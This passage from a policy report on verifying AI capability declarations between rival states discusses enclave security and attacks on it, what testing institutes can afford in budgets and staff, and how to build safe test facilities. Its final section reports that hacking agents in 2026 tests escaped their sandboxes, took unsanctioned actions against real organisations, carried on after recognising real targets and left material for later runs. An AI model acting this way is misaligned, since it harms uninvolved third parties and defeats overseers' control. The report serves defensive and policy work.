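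An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against them. In this pilot Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model, so the testers relied partly on Google itself to keep their prompts hidden from it. Google had hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the system in spring 2025, as *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment* reports, but B would want to choose its own assessor.

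The pilot also used only one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. The two-terabyte model imagined earlier would need at least 25 such chips for the parameters alone, and the enclave would have to protect the links between them. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that NVIDIA's protection for the H100 worked with only one chip at a time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer chips that also encrypt data on these links.

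Larger clusters may leak information in new ways. The paper on the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about a model, even if nobody could read the messages.

Speed is less of a problem, since the extra protection uses under 5% of computing power, according to the 2026 pilot's report. Legal agreements and code reviews take more time, and a rival's lawyers and engineers would presumably need even longer.

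In March 2026 the American centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). They will study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential, including for reasons of national security. The announcement gives effects on workers and productivity as examples, and it does not mention tests with other governments.

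### Would an enclave hold against a hostile state?

A company that cheated in the Gemini pilot would have risked a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. A government trying to break the enclave would have much more money, time and secret expertise than a company.

The enclaves in both pilots depended on technology from American chip designers, NVIDIA and AMD in the 2024 test and NVIDIA and Intel in the 2026 test. If the United States is A and China is B, China has to trust that no American agency has obtained the manufacturers' certification keys. An agency with those keys could certify a fake chip that would pass all of China's checks. American testers would have the same worry if a Chinese model ran on a Chinese chip.

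In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that relying on features built into AI chips has severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers. They think states may need to replace insecure chips. As a longer-term solution, they suggest publishing the designs of the security components so that many experts can examine them. States would also need a way to scan a finished chip to check that it matches its design.

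It also matters who has the machine, because if the enclave is in A's data centre, A can attack it for as long as it likes. *Attestable Audits* (2025) mentions several known kinds of attack, including side-channel attacks, in which someone works out a secret from indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes. Scher and Thiergart note that NVIDIA did not design its protection to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that AI chips haven't been tested enough in real-world use for anyone to be confident in their security.

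In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack of this kind that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with less than $1,000 of equipment. They recovered signing keys that let them forge attestations for Intel's enclaves. With such a key, A could read B's tasks, or test a weak model and send B a report that appeared to come from a genuine enclave.

If B keeps the machine instead, B can attack it to steal A's weights. A would probably mind that more than B would mind losing some tasks, because B can write new tasks but A can't undo the theft. A would therefore insist on keeping the machine.

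A and B could put the machine in a room that both sides guard and watch with cameras. According to Baker and colleagues, states still need to build small clusters of computers that both sides can physically secure. If A and B trust the room, they depend less on the chip, though the enclave would still stop a guard or engineer from simply copying the files. Baker and colleagues expect that, without better security, states could probably get round verification methods that rely on chips or on monitoring devices attached to them.

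### Is it the model that A declared?

An enclave can take a fingerprint of the model's weights, but B needs something to compare it with. A match with the fingerprint that A handed over six weeks before the joint test showed only that A had not switched models since then, not that anyone used the model.

Scher and Thiergart propose that A also run its ordinary service in enclaves. If the weights and code had the same fingerprints there as in the test, B would know that A's customers were using the tested model. The same comparison would expose hidden code that weakened the model only during the test. A could also show where the weights came from by repeating part of the training under supervision and comparing the result.

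Even small updates cause difficulty because each one changes the model's fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record of every change, which could show that a new version differs only slightly from the tested one. B would still have to decide how much change to allow.

None of this rules out that A has a stronger model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues treat checking for one as a separate task, which involves accounting for the use of known data centres and searching for hidden ones. They suggest whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which states could start without inventing new technology. The results would depend on how many people knew about a hidden model and how well they could lie.

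### Can experts do their work inside an enclave?

The testers in the 2026 pilot used ready-made sets of prompts, but elicitation usually involves more trial and error. A tester reads a failed attempt, guesses what went wrong and tries a different prompt or gives the model another tool. If agreeing on each change took 28 minutes, as it did for each new piece of code in the 2024 pilot, 200 changes would take more than 90 hours.

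A and B could instead approve one flexible program that let B's testers type any prompt. But A would then be hosting encrypted conversations that it could not read, so it could not use session records to catch abuse, as developers normally do. B's testers could ask a model without safeguards to plan a real attack, or collect thousands of answers to train B's own model.

A could limit how much information leaves the enclave. Twenty results, each a success or a failure, amount to 20 bits. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 16 trillion bits, so B couldn't smuggle out a useful part of the model in the scores. But B would also want the transcripts of failed runs, which it could use to train its own model.

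As a compromise, the enclave could encrypt the transcripts so that they opened only with keys from both governments. If B questioned a result, it could ask A to agree to open the relevant transcripts. If A refused, B should give the score less weight.

A test like A's simulated attack requires other computers for the model to attack, but the enclave protects secrets by restricting outside connections. The simulated network would therefore have to run inside the enclave too, giving both sides more software to check.

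Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could make hacking tests safer. If the model tampered with its test environment, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But they also explain that someone who can log in to an enclave might change its code after it sends out its fingerprint. To catch a capable hacking model, the enclave would have to check itself throughout the run.

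If testers need to fine-tune a model or study its internals, Scher and Thiergart think it may be better to send inspectors to a data centre that both sides trust. An enclave could in principle support this work, but A and B would have to specify which code was allowed and what the testers could see in each experiment. Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility of an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both sides would build together and trust to run the experiments. B's experts would then not need direct access to the weights, but A and B would first have to test the bot.

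Other tests need human participants. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI, which can reveal more about a model's danger than its score on written questions. NTI notes that the results depend on who takes part and what resources they have. In a laboratory study, the participants would also have to follow the model's advice with real equipment. An enclave could protect the weights during such a study, but the participants would remember the tasks and the answers.

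## Who has the staff, money and safe facilities to run the tests?

An enclave can keep two governments' secrets from each other, but people still have to write the tasks, find good prompts and read the transcripts of failed runs. Few governments employ many people who can do this, and those people could usually earn far more at the companies whose models they test.

### Is the British institute six or eight times richer?

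CAISI, the American centre, received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But the statement accompanying the 2026 spending bill, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside "up to" $10 million for the centre and at least $55 million for all AI work at NIST, its parent agency.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) lists £66 million for UK AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to maintain current operations. At about $1.33 to the pound, that is $88 million, then $80 million a year.

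Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding, while ABC News puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both can be right, because they probably count American funding differently. Transformer's figure of about $15 million for the American centre includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Neither outlet shows its working, but $88 million divided by $15 million is 5.9, and $80 million divided by $10 million is 8. The eightfold ratio is the better guide to how many permanent staff each institute can afford, since the loan lasts only two years.

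The difference may soon grow. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for UK AISI, without specifying the period it covers. If the money were spread evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, the institute's budget would rise to £100 million a year, about 13 times what the American centre gets now.

In Washington, the AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he proposed this amount in committee in June, then withdrew the amendment because nobody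 could yet say exactly how much the work would cost. According to Transformer, House rules also prevented the bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling of $20 million. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a broader draft bill would give the centre $300 million over three years.

Figures for other institutes are older and harder to compare. The European Commission said in 2024 that its AI Office would have about 140 staff, but most of them would not test models. In 2025 it offered outside contractors about €9 million for technical help with AI safety. Japan's institute had about 30 people in late 2025, when the government said it wanted to double that number quickly and eventually reach 200. Singapore's institute grew out of a university centre that received S$50 million in 2022. In 2024 Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, one of the smaller budgets in the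 International Network.

| Institute | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | $10 million a year, plus a two-year loan | Perhaps 30 |
| UK AISI | £60 million a year planned, plus £120 million over an unstated period | More than 100 technical staff |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million for safety contractors (2025) | About 140 planned, for all its work |
| Japan | No clear figure for testing | About 30 (late 2025) |
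| Singapore | About S$10 million a year for the host centre, if spread over five years | No clear figure |
| Canada | C$10 million a year on average | No clear figure |

The American headcount is inferred from Transformer's statement that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. The British figure comes from DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. None of these budgets pays only for testing. UK AISI, for example, also does its own research and funds outside researchers.

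### Why money alone won't hire the testers

UK AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article in The Star. That is a good salary for a British civil servant, but many of these staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. The institute therefore has to rely on people who want to do public service for a while.

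American officials want to recruit in a similar way. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the centre should attract talented people for "tours of duty" and would need more resources to do so. The bill would let the centre pay some experts more than normal government rates. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) caps their pay at the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000, and their number at 15. Obernolte also proposed removing the limit of 15, but withdrew that amendment too.

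Short tours bring in people who know the latest elicitation methods. But they also give B a reason to doubt the results, since a tester who hopes to return to a developer may not want to embarrass it. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the institute. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by the time of the New York Times article it seemed that it might soon be worth $900 billion. A rule that made every tester sell such shares, or barred them from joining a developer for two years after they left, would make the results more credible, but it would also make it harder to hire testers.

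Security clearances further limit who can run the tests. American clearances are normally open only to citizens, and a top-secret one can take more than six months. A tester on a two-year posting who waits six months for clearance spends a quarter of that time unable to work on classified tests.

Britain has gained from hiring foreigners such as Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the UK AISI team that tries to break through models' safeguards. The House bill would let the American centre exchange staff and information with similar institutes abroad, but not with those in "foreign adversaries", a legal category that includes China. A joint American and Chinese team would therefore need some other legal authority.

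Weapons expertise is the hardest to find outside a few governments. A good programmer can learn to run a hacking test, but judging whether a model's advice would help someone build a nuclear weapon takes a person who knows how such weapons work. Most countries have no such experts, and those that do restrict what these experts may say. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 and 2004, the IAEA relied on experts from nuclear-armed states to examine the bomb drawings. A neutral AI body would probably have to do the same, even if its members wanted testers from all countries.

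### Seven years is a long time in AI

The IAEA and the OPCW hire inspectors as individuals through open competition. Both look for technical skill first but also try to recruit from many countries. New inspectors train for several months before they work on their own. The IAEA also trains people from developing countries, some of whom later become inspectors. It also accepts experts whose governments pay their salaries.

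The IAEA normally employs professional staff for at most seven years, with exceptions, and the OPCW has the same general limit. Rotation gives people from more countries a turn and stops inspectors from becoming too attached to the job or to the people they inspect, but it also means that both organisations keep losing experienced staff.

An AI body would lose trained testers faster. If training takes three months, it uses about 4% of a tester's time over a seven-year stay, but 12.5% over a two-year stay. The body could bring former testers back for short assignments, but by then they might work for a developer.

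Experience goes out of date faster in AI testing than in nuclear inspection. An inspector who learned to measure uranium ten years ago can still do it, but an AI tester who left the field in 2024 would know little about how to get the best performance from a 2026 agent. Two- or three-year terms may therefore suit an AI testing body better than seven-year terms, provided a small permanent staff looks after the test materials and records.

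### How many testers would the declarations need?

Suppose A declares 12 models a year. The test covers four fields (hacking, biology, chemistry and the ability to escape human control), and each field takes six person-weeks. Together that makes

12 × 4 × 6 = 288 person-weeks a year

A full-time tester might work 44 weeks a year, so A needs about 6.5 testers. The table applies the same assumptions to the other arrangements. Under the neutral body, two institutes each test A's model and two control models, as in the earlier example.

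| Arrangement | Person-weeks a year | Full-time testers |
|---|---|---|
| A's own institute | 288 | 6.5 |
| Joint testing with two full national crews | 576 | 13 |
| Neutral body using two institutes, with two controls per test | 1,728 | 39 |

The last row assumes that controls take as long to test as A's model. Reusing earlier results on the controls would lower the number but make the controls easier to recognise.

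Published figures support some of these assumptions. By early 2026, UK AISI had tested more than 30 models in a little under two and a half years, or about a dozen a year. It has worked on hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people, which suggests that four fields is a reasonable assumption.

The six-week figure is much less certain, because no institute appears to publish how long a test takes. UK AISI's headcount gives a very rough upper limit on the staff time per test. A hundred technical staff working 44 weeks a year provide 4,400 person-weeks, or about 370 for each of a dozen models, compared with 24 in the estimate. Much of that time must go into research and software. If a quarter of it went into testing new models, the dozen models would require 25 full-time staff instead of 6.5.

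A small state could still contribute by covering one field for all 12 models. This would take 72 person-weeks, which two full-time testers could complete in under a year. But if one of them left, the state would lose half its team.

### What the sum leaves out

The original estimate's largest omission is probably the work of building new tests. Testers need harder tasks once models solve nearly all the existing ones, because the results no longer show which model is more capable. They also have to replace tasks that a developer has seen. In the joint test described earlier, B used up ten simulated networks in a day. For 12 such tests a year, B would need 120 networks. If each network takes three person-weeks to build, that adds 360 person-weeks, more than the entire original estimate.

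If each model needs one further test, at half the original effort, to keep its score current, retesting adds 144 person-weeks. A single national crew would then need 792 person-weeks, or 18 testers, which is more than half of the American centre's probable staff. The 15 specially paid experts in the House bill wouldn't be enough, even if they did nothing else.

Developers also don't submit models at regular intervals. If three submit models at once and want results in six weeks, the tests need 12 people for that period, even without any new tasks. Those people need the right skills, since a spare chemist can't take over a hacking test.

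The salaries are affordable. Eighteen testers on UK AISI's top rate of £145,000 would cost £2.6 million a year, or about $3.5 million. Paying each of them $2 million to match a package at an AI company would cost $36 million.

Computing power could easily cost more than the staff. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that UK AISI has cautioned that cheap tests can make a model look less capable at hacking than it is, and that the most informative tests may be expensive. Suppose a full test has 50 tasks in each of the four fields, with ten attempts at each task, and each attempt costs $500. That price is invented, and many tasks would be much cheaper, but at that rate testing one model would cost $1 million. Testing 12 models would cost $12 million, more than the American centre's annual appropriation. A poor institute that cut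 the number of attempts to save money could miss a dangerous ability even if its testers were competent.

Developers could donate the computing time, but this would make the institute somewhat less independent. Under a similar arrangement, OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model credits, according to HM Treasury. The conflict of interest is smaller there than it would be for a declaration, because the lab will detect and track biological threats rather than judge its donors' models.

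### What does a safe test facility need?

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team discovered the unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol described earlier when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems. UK AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovery.

Internet access made the test more realistic, because real attackers use the internet, but it also let the agents act against people who had never agreed to take part. The institute still doesn't know when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test.

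Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used this material. This was bad for the measurement as well as for safety. If the tenth run succeeds because of something the third run left behind, a success rate of "2 in 10" no longer describes ten independent attempts.

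Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of the institute's runs. At that rate, a 20-run test would have about an 82% chance of at least one run with such an action. This is only a rough guide to the danger of an open test, because the rate would vary with the task and the model, and the shared material may have raised it.

Sealed environments can fail too. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its hacking test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but Irregular, the private firm that provided the test environment, had set it up wrongly. OpenAI said the same kind of failure had occurred when Irregular tested its models. If A and B hired the same contractor, their facilities could have the same flaw.

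Testers can't count on a model to detect that it has reached real systems and then stop. In Anthropic's three incidents, Opus 4.7 identified the systems as real and carried on. Mythos 5 first identified them as real, then classed them as a simulation. A newer internal model stopped once it identified the target as real, though Anthropic thought it had still gone too far.

Any tester of capable hacking agents, whether national, joint or neutral, would therefore need at least these precautions:

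1. The test network has no route to the internet. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the only outside connection goes there and carries nothing except prompts and answers.
2. Before each test, someone who didn't build the network tries to get out of it.
3. Staff watch the traffic while the test runs, and software cuts the connection automatically if anything tries to leave. An hour is quick for a human investigation but a long time for an agent.
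4. Each run starts with new accounts and clean computers, so agents can't leave anything for later runs.
5. The testers know in advance whom to warn if something escapes, including the victims.

A sealed network makes the tests harder to build. To test whether an agent would deceive a programmer into accepting malicious code, for example, testers have to simulate the programmer and the website. They could open a limited connection for a test that needs one, but only with closer monitoring and permission from the people at the other end.

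If a model escaped during a test between rival states, it could cause the kind of crisis that declarations are meant to prevent. If A's model escaped from a joint test and attacked a hospital in B, officials in B would see an attack from A's data centre and might not know that B's own testers had been present. Both teams should be able to stop any run without asking the other, and both governments should have someone on duty who knows about the test. A neutral body would also need an agreement on who compensates victims, because international organisations usually have legal immunity in national courts.

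Britain is paying separately for part of this work. Its 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. That is more than the American centre would receive in four years at its current level of appropriations. A secure facility costs much the same whether it tests one model a year or twelve, so small institutes would save a lot by sharing one. Allies could send their testers to a facility run by one of them, but a rival would first want to inspect the building, the monitoring software and the people who operate it.
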